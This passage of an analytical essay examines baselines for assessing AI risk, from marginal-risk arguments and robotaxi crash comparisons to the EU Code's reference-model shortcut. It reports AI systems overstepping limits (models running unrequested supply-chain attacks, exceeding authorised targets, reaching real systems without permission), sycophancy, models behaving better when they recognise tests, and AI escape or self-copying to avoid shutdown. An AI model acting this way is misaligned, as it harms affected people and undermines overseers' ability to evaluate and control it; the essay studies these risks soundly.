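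Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and causes one serious accident a year per million users, for a total of 10. A more careful company has 50 million users and a fifth of that accident rate, so it also causes 10 a year. If the careful company lowers its safeguards to the careless company's level, it will cause 50 a year, and the total will rise from 20 to 60 even though its product is no worse than one already on sale. To judge accident risk, an assessor therefore has to count users as well as compare models.

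Loss of control depends more on the number of systems. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double that probability. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. The harm could grow faster than the number of escapes, because escaped systems might exchange code and strategies or amplify each other's behaviour. Loss of control has no clear counterpart to the attacker who would simply have used another model.

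### When each cause is enough on its own

The post-AI baseline has another weakness, which better information about rivals would not fix. When more causes are present than are needed to produce a harm, removing any one of them may not prevent it. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who works in five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at their mine, so the marginal harm from each mine is zero even though the mines together caused the disease.

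Some courts would hold every owner liable without applying the usual test of whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold closely resembles that test. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar liability, though they do not attempt a full legal analysis. A company that had recognised a risk, installed safeguards and later weakened them because of a competitor would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

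The same problem can arise with probabilities. Suppose each AI developer has an 80% chance of building a system capable of killing everyone, and a 90% chance of misaligning any such system it builds, in which case the system kills everyone. The first such system built determines the outcome, because an aligned one would prevent later misaligned ones.

| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
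|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The three developers are identical, so each can treat the other two as the baseline and report a marginal risk of 2.88 percentage points. The three reports add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk. Splitting the total equally would give each developer 29.76 points. The order of arrival does not help assign responsibility either, because it would put most of the risk on whichever developer happened to come first.

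The gap is this large only because the risk is so high. If each developer independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would raise the total from 1.99% to 2.97%, or by almost the full percentage point. It would add less if all three used similar methods and would fail for the same reason. The post-AI baseline therefore makes an additional developer look least important when the world is already in great danger. Anthropic's special rules for marginal risk apply in that situation, so the requirement to report the absolute risk as well matters a great deal.

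### What a single company controls

A developer can reply that it controls only its own share of the risk. In the example, one developer's withdrawal lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 89.28% to 86.4%. Anthropic argues that stopping alone could even make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

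The example can be changed to fit this argument by supposing that the third developer is more careful and has only a 50% chance of misaligning its system. The three are equally likely to finish first, so adding this developer reduces the chance of catastrophe from 86.4% to about 76%. Its marginal risk is negative, and withdrawing would be a mistake. But this result assumes that the developer is that much safer and that its presence does not make the others hurry, both of which a company has an interest in believing.

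The reply also treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as a comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but whether those risks are unavoidable may depend partly on what Anthropic does. Its rivals can make the same argument by including Anthropic's models in their baseline. If all three developers in the example stopped together, the risk would fall from 89.28% to zero, but a calculation that changes one developer at a time cannot show this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern it.

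Both companies accept that they need outside help with this. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant developers. OpenAI has called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Critics, including Nathan Calvin, object that Anthropic has meanwhile given up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about the risk. Calvin's complaints appear in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

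The reply is a fair defence of a company that declines to stop alone, provided the company's estimates are honest. But it does not make the resulting risk acceptable, because even 2.88 percentage points is a large addition to the chance that everyone dies.

### The race to the bottom

If every developer may lower its safeguards because a rival's are weaker, the least responsible company sets the standard for all of them. Suppose three companies block 99%, 98% and 97% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. If the first three decide their extra protection is pointless and drop to 61%, they will each let through 39% of dangerous requests, up from 1% to 3%. Williams and colleagues think intense competition makes such a sudden decline possible unless a government or regulator intervenes. Standards could also slip gradually, through many small increases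 in risk.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also warn, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, that measuring risk relative to competitors could allow companies to weaken their standards collectively. If a company has stated the most risk it will accept, outsiders can check for such a change against that fixed limit. The researchers graded twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining this limit.

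OpenAI says it will avoid a race to the bottom by staying more protective than the rival it is responding to. If two companies both kept this promise, neither could become less protective than the other, so they could not keep lowering their protections in response to each other. But the promise does little if a third company has not made it. In the example, OpenAI could go from 99% to 61% and still be more protective than the company at 60%. If that company later fell to 40%, OpenAI could drop to 41%.

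The other conditions in the clause would have to prevent this. Announcing the change would expose OpenAI to public criticism. A fall from 99% to 61% should also violate the requirement not to increase the overall risk meaningfully, at least if many people who would misuse the model don't know about the weaker one or can't use it. But OpenAI itself judges whether an increase is meaningful, and it has set no margin in advance.

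## Comparing with people who do the same work

A developer that uses a human baseline must show that its system makes no more mistakes than the people who do the job now. Like the pre-AI baseline, this standard does not fall when a rival releases a carelessly built product. The main argument for it is that society already tolerates the risks of people doing the same work. Human drivers kill people every day, yet hardly anyone wants to ban driving, so a machine that does the same driving with fewer crashes should also be acceptable.

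Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be "flawless" while accepting a deadly human record. Waiting for a flawless machine also causes deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, cites a RAND Corporation study which found that releasing a system only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer one.

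Driving is a good test of the human baseline because police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. Few other jobs have such records.

### Building a human crash rate

The basic measure is the number of vehicles involved in crashes per mile driven. In 2022, American drivers covered 3.2 trillion miles, and police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving about 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. Compared with 1.9, a robotaxi that crashed as often as a human driver would look about 75% more dangerous.

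Crash records are also less complete for human drivers than for robotaxis. Until June 2025, robotaxi operators had to report even slight physical contact to the American road safety regulator, while human drivers often don't report their crashes. Waymo uses a federal estimate that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes, so it divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. The estimate is national, and under-reporting may differ from city to city.

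In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) removed minor robotaxi crashes instead of adjusting the human figures. They read 736 crash reports from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%. These judgements are subjective, but the reports give them some support. The reports mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers judged reportable and 16% of the others.

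Researchers can reduce the problem by looking only at crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, since people are more likely to report these. Such crashes are rarer, so the comparison needs more miles of driving.

Roads and places have to match too. Both Waymo and the Institute exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars had driven little or not at all. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This gives a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate is slightly higher in San Francisco (0.67 against 0.56), but its reduction relative to human drivers looks larger there (90% against 71%) because the human benchmark is so much higher.

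Neither Waymo's published rates nor the Institute's adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures they use are annual totals or averages. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers in which Waymo separately studied how time and place affect crash risk. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than humans do, the comparison overstates their crash risk relative to human drivers'.

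### How Waymo compares

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo had significantly fewer injury crashes, airbag crashes and suspected serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, and was not significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types. The largest reduction was at intersections. Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million miles using the same methods, but the larger dataset has not been peer-reviewed.

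| Source | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Injury crashes at intersections | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Airbag crashes at intersections | 91% | 76% to 98% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | All police-reportable crashes | 68% | 60% to 75% |
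| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Injury crashes | 81% | 68% to 89% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Injury crashes | 82% | – |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or worse | 95% | – |

The last row rests on about three Waymo crashes, where the human benchmark predicts about 58.

The Institute's study, which is independent of Waymo apart from using the company's mileage figures, also found that Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers. But Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate of 6.71 for the same rate. The correction for under-reporting explains a factor of only about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from location, because the Institute averaged over the whole urban area while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards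 the streets its taxis use.

Waymo still does much better than human drivers on either figure. Its injury crash rate in San Francisco is about three-quarters below the human rate in the Institute's data and 90% below it in Waymo's. The conclusion holds because the difference is so large and because each team counted Waymo crashes on the same basis as human ones. If a system were only 20% better than people, the choice between two such baselines could easily reverse the conclusion.

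The results are weaker for particular places and crash types. The Institute found that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but Waymo had only two reportable crashes there. Nearly half of Waymo's cars in reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbag crashes fell by a similar proportion, and its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

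None of this shows that other companies' robotaxis are safe. Most of those companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the proportions of different crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show whether there were more crashes or fewer.

### Average drivers and careful drivers

The human rate in these studies includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not make a system "safe", and distinguish how people actually drive from how well a person *could* drive. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the stricter standard, requiring the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

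The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions. In an invented example, people drive 90% of their miles carefully, with 2 crashes per million miles, and the other 10% while drunk or distracted, with 22, for an average of 4. A robotaxi with 3 crashes per million miles has 25% fewer than the average driver but 50% more than the careful one. It prevents 19 crashes per million miles if it replaces drunk or distracted drivers, but adds one if it replaces careful taxi drivers. To predict its effect on road safety, an assessor therefore needs to know whose driving it replaces, which may not match either standard.

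The average is nevertheless the usual choice, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. In its collision-avoidance tests, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, but it can't derive a crash rate per mile from that model. It also says that public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers are too limited for a full comparison.

Comparing robotaxis with human drivers also means comparing their cars. CleanTechnica argues that robotaxis should be compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes how insurance researchers working with Waymo did this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than the newest ones, so the age of the cars explains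 little of its advantage.

The choice of benchmark may explain some of Tesla's reported safety advantage. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes Tesla's claim of about 5.1 million miles per major collision with its supervised driving system engaged, against about 0.7 million for an American benchmark. The benchmark includes many older cars without safety technology. A person is also supposed to watch the road while Tesla's system drives, so the comparison is between people with the system and people without it.

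Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to using car drivers as the baseline. It cites an estimate that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of public transport passengers, so someone who switches from the bus to a robotaxi may be less safe even if the robotaxi is safer than every human driver. It adds that collision counts omit robotaxis that block emergency vehicles, pass school buses or add traffic by driving around empty. The added traffic is unlikely to cancel Waymo's advantage over human drivers. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so they would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased.

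### Which people to test against

For most AI systems, researchers have to recruit people for the human baseline themselves, and they may be measuring a dangerous skill instead of an error rate. Although a robotaxi that outperforms human drivers is safer than they are, a chatbot that outperforms people at persuasion may be more dangerous, because someone could use it for fraud or propaganda.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) first compared AI with laypeople and elite competitive debaters, and the AI changed attitudes more than either group did. Because skill in debating tournaments might not carry over to ordinary conversation, the researchers then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted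 them by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5).

The AI beat every group, but what that means for risk depends on the group. Beating laypeople shows that AI could help an amateur who wants to persuade strangers. A political campaign can already hire professionals, so the canvassers are the right comparison for it. Even they may not have been at their best, because the conversations were in writing and a canvasser's skill may depend partly on voice and presence. The result also applies only to a single conversation. A popular chatbot could hold 10,000 conversations in a day, so it could have far more influence than a canvasser even if it were no more persuasive in each one.

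### When nobody knows the right answer

A crash is plainly a bad outcome, but many jobs have no agreed record of mistakes. Chen and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO give several reasons. When a judge denies bail, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. A government may hire a supplier whose fraud is discovered years later. Some organisations could check their staff's decisions but prefer not to.

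An assessor using their MARIA framework therefore compares how the new system and the existing process behave, without judging which is correct. The assessor can choose from three kinds of measure. *Predictability* is whether a system gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords the question. *Capability* is how well and how efficiently it does the task, including how often it agrees with human reviewers. *Interaction dominance* is how it performs against the other system in games with simple scoring, such as trying to change the opponent's mind. One system ranks above another only if it is no worse on every chosen measure and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the assessor has to call the two incomparable.

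*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of comparison to government tenders, which two people normally score independently. A pilot system replaced one of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The developers gave it the scoring criteria but did not train it on past scores, because a model trained on them might agree with people merely by copying them. On 200 synthetic tenders, the two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and the human and the AI 2.8% of the time. The marginal risk was therefore −0.2 percentage points, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the AI can be safely adopted.

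The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. If the percentages count tenders, a difference of 0.2 percentage points among 200 tenders is less than half a tender. The researchers had set a tolerance of 5%, but they compared it with the new pair's 2.8% inconsistency. A test of whether the AI had made things worse would compare the tolerance with the change in inconsistency. A tolerance of 5 points for the change would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%, which seems very generous. Chen and colleagues studied an AI document reviewer and found that people generally agreed less with the AI than with each other.

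Agreement also doesn't show that reviewers are right, because two reviewers can favour the same bad supplier. MARIA doesn't try to solve this problem. It assumes that the human process carries a tolerable risk, and that the AI brings no new kind of risk that would overwhelm the existing safeguards. The second assumption is doubtful for tenders, because a supplier could hide instructions to the AI in its documents. Chen and colleagues list this attack, called prompt injection, among the new risks they found. Tests with synthetic tenders would reveal this risk only if the testers planted such instructions.

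### Errors that repeat

Chen and colleagues also noticed a mild shift in the AI's scores that may favour large suppliers. A human reviewer with that bias affects only the tenders they read, but a biased model affects every tender at every agency that uses it. Human errors also partly cancel out because they vary from person to person, while copies of a model tend to make the same errors.

An average error rate does not show whether errors happen together. Suppose 10,000 human drivers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash on any day, independently of each other. Together they will average one crash a day and almost never have more than ten. Now suppose a fleet of 10,000 robotaxis has no faults except a software flaw that, on any day, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making every car crash seriously. The fleet also averages one crash a day, but there is about a 90% chance that it has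 none in 1,000 days. A comparison with human drivers over those crash-free days would make it look perfect. If the flaw then caused a crash in every car, hospitals would have to deal with 10,000 crashes at once.

This is an extreme case, and a shared design also lets a developer correct a flaw in every car with one update, though updates can introduce flaws too. Waymo mostly pools its miles across software releases, so a good record over 271.3 million miles doesn't rule out a serious flaw in the newest release. Waymo relies on separate tests before each release to check for such flaws.

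Human rates are least useful for judging the worst outcomes. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of having none. Waymo had none over those miles, but this is weak evidence that it is less deadly. The company says it still has too few miles to test fatal crashes separately.

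More driving will eventually settle that question, because human drivers have a fatal crash rate to compare with. There is no human rate for an entire fleet failing on the same morning, or for an AI system copying itself onto other computers to avoid being shut down. An assessor could set the human rate for such events at zero, but subtracting zero would leave the AI system's estimated risk unchanged, as it does with the pre-AI baseline for loss of control.

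### When AI changes the human baseline

People's performance also changes as AI becomes part of their work. Insurance data already show fewer claims for newer cars, which typically have better safety features, so human drivers' records increasingly reflect some help from automation. AI search summaries create the same difficulty for control groups in uplift trials.

A successful system can make its own advantage look smaller by lowering the human crash rate it is compared with. In the invented example, human drivers average 4 crashes per million miles. If half of all drunk and distracted driving moves to robotaxis, the remaining human drivers average about 3. The robotaxi's rate is still 3, so its 25% advantage has almost disappeared, even though it has prevented many crashes. An assessor can avoid this by using the human rate from before the robotaxis arrived, but will then credit the robotaxis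 with any later improvements in roads and ordinary cars.

The reviewers in the tender trial scored independently, but in actual use the AI gives the remaining human reviewer its assessment and reasons. A busy reviewer may accept them without checking, which would lower the inconsistency rate without improving the decisions.

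## Comparing with the system's own earlier version

A developer that compares a new model with its predecessor knows its baseline far better than an outsider could. It has the old model's weights, the details of its training, and a record of what went wrong in use, whereas it would have to guess at much of this for a rival's model. It can give both versions the same tasks, tools, and elicitation. Because it made the changes between them, it also has some idea where to look if the results differ.

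The comparison can work even when the test is poor. Suppose a test catches only half of a model's failures. If the old version fails 4% of the time and the new one 8%, the test gives 2% and 4%. Both figures are too low, but the developer still learns that the failure rate has doubled. The comparison fails if the new version is better at recognising tests and behaves well during them. If the test catches only a fifth of the new version's failures, it gives 1.6%, and the new version wrongly appears safer than the old one.

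Developers keep changing their tests, so they have to rerun the old model to compare it with the new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, includes results from CoBench, an internal test of whether a model can find the causes of real engineering faults. Anthropic had added problems to the test since its August report, so it gave scores for two older models on the enlarged set. Outsiders often can't rerun an old model once its developer has withdrawn it. A developer's scores can also be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the original test.

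### The railway rule

The European transport principle GAMAB ("globally at least as good") is an older form of this comparison. "Globally" means that regulators judge the system as a whole. For example, a hypothetical metro line has 10 accidents a decade, 8 collisions and 2 involving doors. Its driverless replacement has 3 collisions and 4 door accidents. Door accidents have doubled, but the total has fallen from 10 to 7, so the new line passes. The standard also tightens over time, because the next replacement can have at most 7 accidents a decade.

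European railway law includes a related method, comparison with a reference system. A company proposing a change can use this method, follow a recognised code of practice, or estimate the risk explicitly. According to the study notes *Use of reference system*, the reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval in the country where the new system will run. The two systems must also have similar functions and interfaces and operate under similar conditions, and the new system must include the reference system's safety measures. For complex or innovative changes, companies often estimate the risk explicitly instead.

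AI developers have much less experience with their reference systems than railway engineers have with theirs. A train may run for decades before an engineer uses it as a reference, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 39 days later. A rare fault in Opus 5 might well have gone undiscovered in that time.

### The safe reference model in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, large-scale dangers such as helping people build biological weapons. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show how they meet these duties. However, Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the drafters, includes the warning that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In September 2026, Anthropic still listed the Code among the rules its compliance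 framework is meant to satisfy.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 10 July 2025) contains a shortcut for models that are no riskier than one whose risk is already acceptable. Appendix 2 of the chapter sets out how a developer qualifies for it. The developer applies the test separately to each systemic risk, so a model can qualify for the shortcut on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk. Under GAMAB, a lower risk of one could offset a higher risk of the other.

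The developer begins by choosing a safe reference model, which has to meet three conditions:

- **History.** Either the model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the Code's full process. In the latter case, the developer must have found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received a report on it.
- **Visibility.** The developer must know enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the developer's own models. Another company's model can also serve if the developer has all the information it needs, including the weights.
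- **No contrary evidence.** There must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference. The new one counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

- **No new scenario.** After looking for ways in which the new model could cause the harm, the developer foresees none that differs materially from those for the reference model.
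- **No higher scores.** On relevant, up-to-date benchmarks that are cheap to run, all the new model's scores are equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Lower is better here because the benchmarks measure dangerous abilities. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- **No worrying differences.** The developer knows of no change in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it has risen.

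Benchmarks alone are not enough, because new affordances can raise the risk without changing the scores. But a rule that no score may be higher than the earlier version's becomes harder to pass by chance as the number of benchmarks grows.

The developer also has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in what it knows about the reference model. This margin lowers the score the new model is allowed, whereas a non-inferiority margin raises it. If the reference model scores 40% on a test of dangerous biology, the new model can score up to 42% under a non-inferiority margin of 2 points, but only up to 38% under a safety margin of 2 points. The Code sets no number for the safety margin, and it is unclear how the margin fits with the permission to disregard small gains. A new model that scores 41% could pass because its gain is minor or fail because it leaves no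 margin.

### What the shortcut saves

A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates of its report to the AI Office. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. The developer must still identify the risks, keep its safeguards in place and report to the AI Office before release.

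For theft, the Code instead uses a post-AI baseline. It exempts a developer from the security commitment if the developer's model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download.

A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risks were unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference model against which the newer model qualifies, or to complete every step it skipped. Some grace period is reasonable because independent evaluations take time to arrange, but six months is long compared with the 39 days between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. A developer could release several more models before it had to finish checking the newer model.

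Anthropic used similar reasoning, under its own policy, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The company had already rated Claude Fable 5 as having very low alignment risk. This is the risk that a model causes serious harm by pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. The argument suits a model like Opus 5, but it would not work for a flagship model with much stronger cyber abilities than its predecessor, because that model's scores would be higher.

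The shortcut's main weakness is that the developer judges whether its own model qualifies, and a model that qualifies gets less outside testing. If the developer has overlooked something, the outside testers most likely to notice it may not be involved.

### GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and overlooked that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

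OpenAI had compared the new version with the old one, as this baseline requires. The new version generally looked good on the company's standard tests, including tests of behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users.

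No test before release was designed to detect sycophancy. OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and its tests of hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. Sycophancy may even have improved the model's results in the A/B test, because OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to judge such tests, and people sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. OpenAI had also added the same kind of ratings to the signals it trained the model on, so training could make the model more sycophantic and raise its approval at the same time.

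OpenAI also knew what it had changed. The update combined several adjustments, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A developer that tests each change separately against the previous version can miss such interactions, so it also has to test the finished model.

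GPT-4o might have passed the EU test if sycophancy had counted as a systemic risk and the Code had existed at the time. There was no benchmark to show an increase, so the result would have depended on whether OpenAI should have foreseen that training on users' approval would make the model more sycophantic. In hindsight this seems foreseeable, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. But a developer under pressure to release could probably have convinced itself otherwise.

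The earlier version was still useful because it gave OpenAI a working version to return to. The testers who felt that something was wrong were also comparing the update with what they were used to. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and block a launch over behavioural problems even when the numbers look good.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

The developer of GPT-6 Astra and an outside evaluator compared it with the same predecessor and got opposite results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced on 28 September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack harms people through software they trust, usually by hiding malicious code in it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never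 completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%.

In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra did better than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found that, in realistic browsing and office tasks, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions nobody had asked for, such as unauthorised transactions.

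| Model | Completed an unrequested attack (AISI) | Went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 0% |

Both results could be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. AISI tested Astra before its release, in a simulation that touched no real systems, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. AISI's figures therefore show how the model tends to behave without those safeguards, and the risk from the released product should be lower.

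The instructions also mattered. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A human supervisor might have refused, in which case Astra's habit of asking would have made it safer than a model that attacks without warning. But the ambiguous reply can't explain all the attacks, because Astra still occasionally completed one on a simulated out-of-scope target after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

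A completed attack also requires skill. If two equally willing models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs, but one succeeds in 15% of its attempts and the other in 70%, they will complete attacks in 6% and 28% of runs. Astra is certainly more skilled than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test on a simulated company network, where Astra achieved its goal in every completed run and Sol failed every time. But AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than Sol, as well as completing more attacks, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The completion rate is still closer to what matters for the people at risk.

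AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. A model that detects signs of a simulation may attack more because nothing is real, or less because someone is watching. If Astra recognises simulations more often than Sol does, the comparison could be wrong in either direction.

The evidence supports only the conclusion that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out an unrequested attack when its classifiers were off and its instructions left room for one. It doesn't establish that Astra is riskier in ordinary use. But OpenAI's 0% can't establish that Astra is safer, because an outside evaluator has found situations in which it does much worse. OpenAI's own comparison alone would have given it little reason to suspect that such situations existed.

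### Anthropic's risk rating

In 2026, Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk stayed at "very low" through several model releases and then rose to "low" without a new one.

| Date | What Anthropic assessed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Very low |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
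| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview |
| August | Models covered by its risk report | Low |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low |

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview's greater capability and autonomy as one consideration, and also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 compared the model only with earlier Sonnets, which are smaller than Anthropic's flagship models. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the rating for Opus 5 and finds it unsurprising given the company's findings. A reader who saw only the label would have noticed no change between April and July, although Anthropic had said the risk was higher than before.

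Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the change to "low" on 14 August. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents. On 30 July, the company reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after a misconfigured test environment left the models connected to the internet. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of AISI's own tests. In all these cases, the testers had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

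Anthropic still thought its arguments probably supported "very low" for the models in the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* concludes that the company raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence. That distinction seems too sharp, because the incidents were themselves evidence about the models. They also showed that Anthropic's tests had been missing more than it thought, which was a reason to trust the test results less.

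In August, Anthropic changed its estimate of a risk that was already there; the models themselves had not become more dangerous. A developer has to reassess the predecessor whenever it learns something that applies to both models. In an invented example, a developer estimates the old model's risk at 0.10% and the new one's at 0.12%, then learns of incidents that lead it to add 0.20 percentage points to both. Comparing the new model's revised 0.32% with the old model's published 0.10% gives an increase of 0.22 points, eleven times the real difference of 0.02. The ratings alone therefore don't show that Fable 5.1, rated "low", is riskier than Opus 5, which was rated "very low" before the incidents came to light.

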